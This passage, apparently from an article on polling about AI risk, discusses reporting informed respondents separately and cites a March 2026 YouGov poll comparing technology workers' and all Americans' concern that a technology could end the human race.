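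The informed 5 percent's answers would still be useful, but pollsters would have to report them separately. The closest available figure is from the March 2026 poll, in which YouGov asked whether a technology would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43 percent were concerned, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. Most of these current and former technology workers have probably never worked on advanced AI, so the figure provides little evidence of how a well-informed group would answer.
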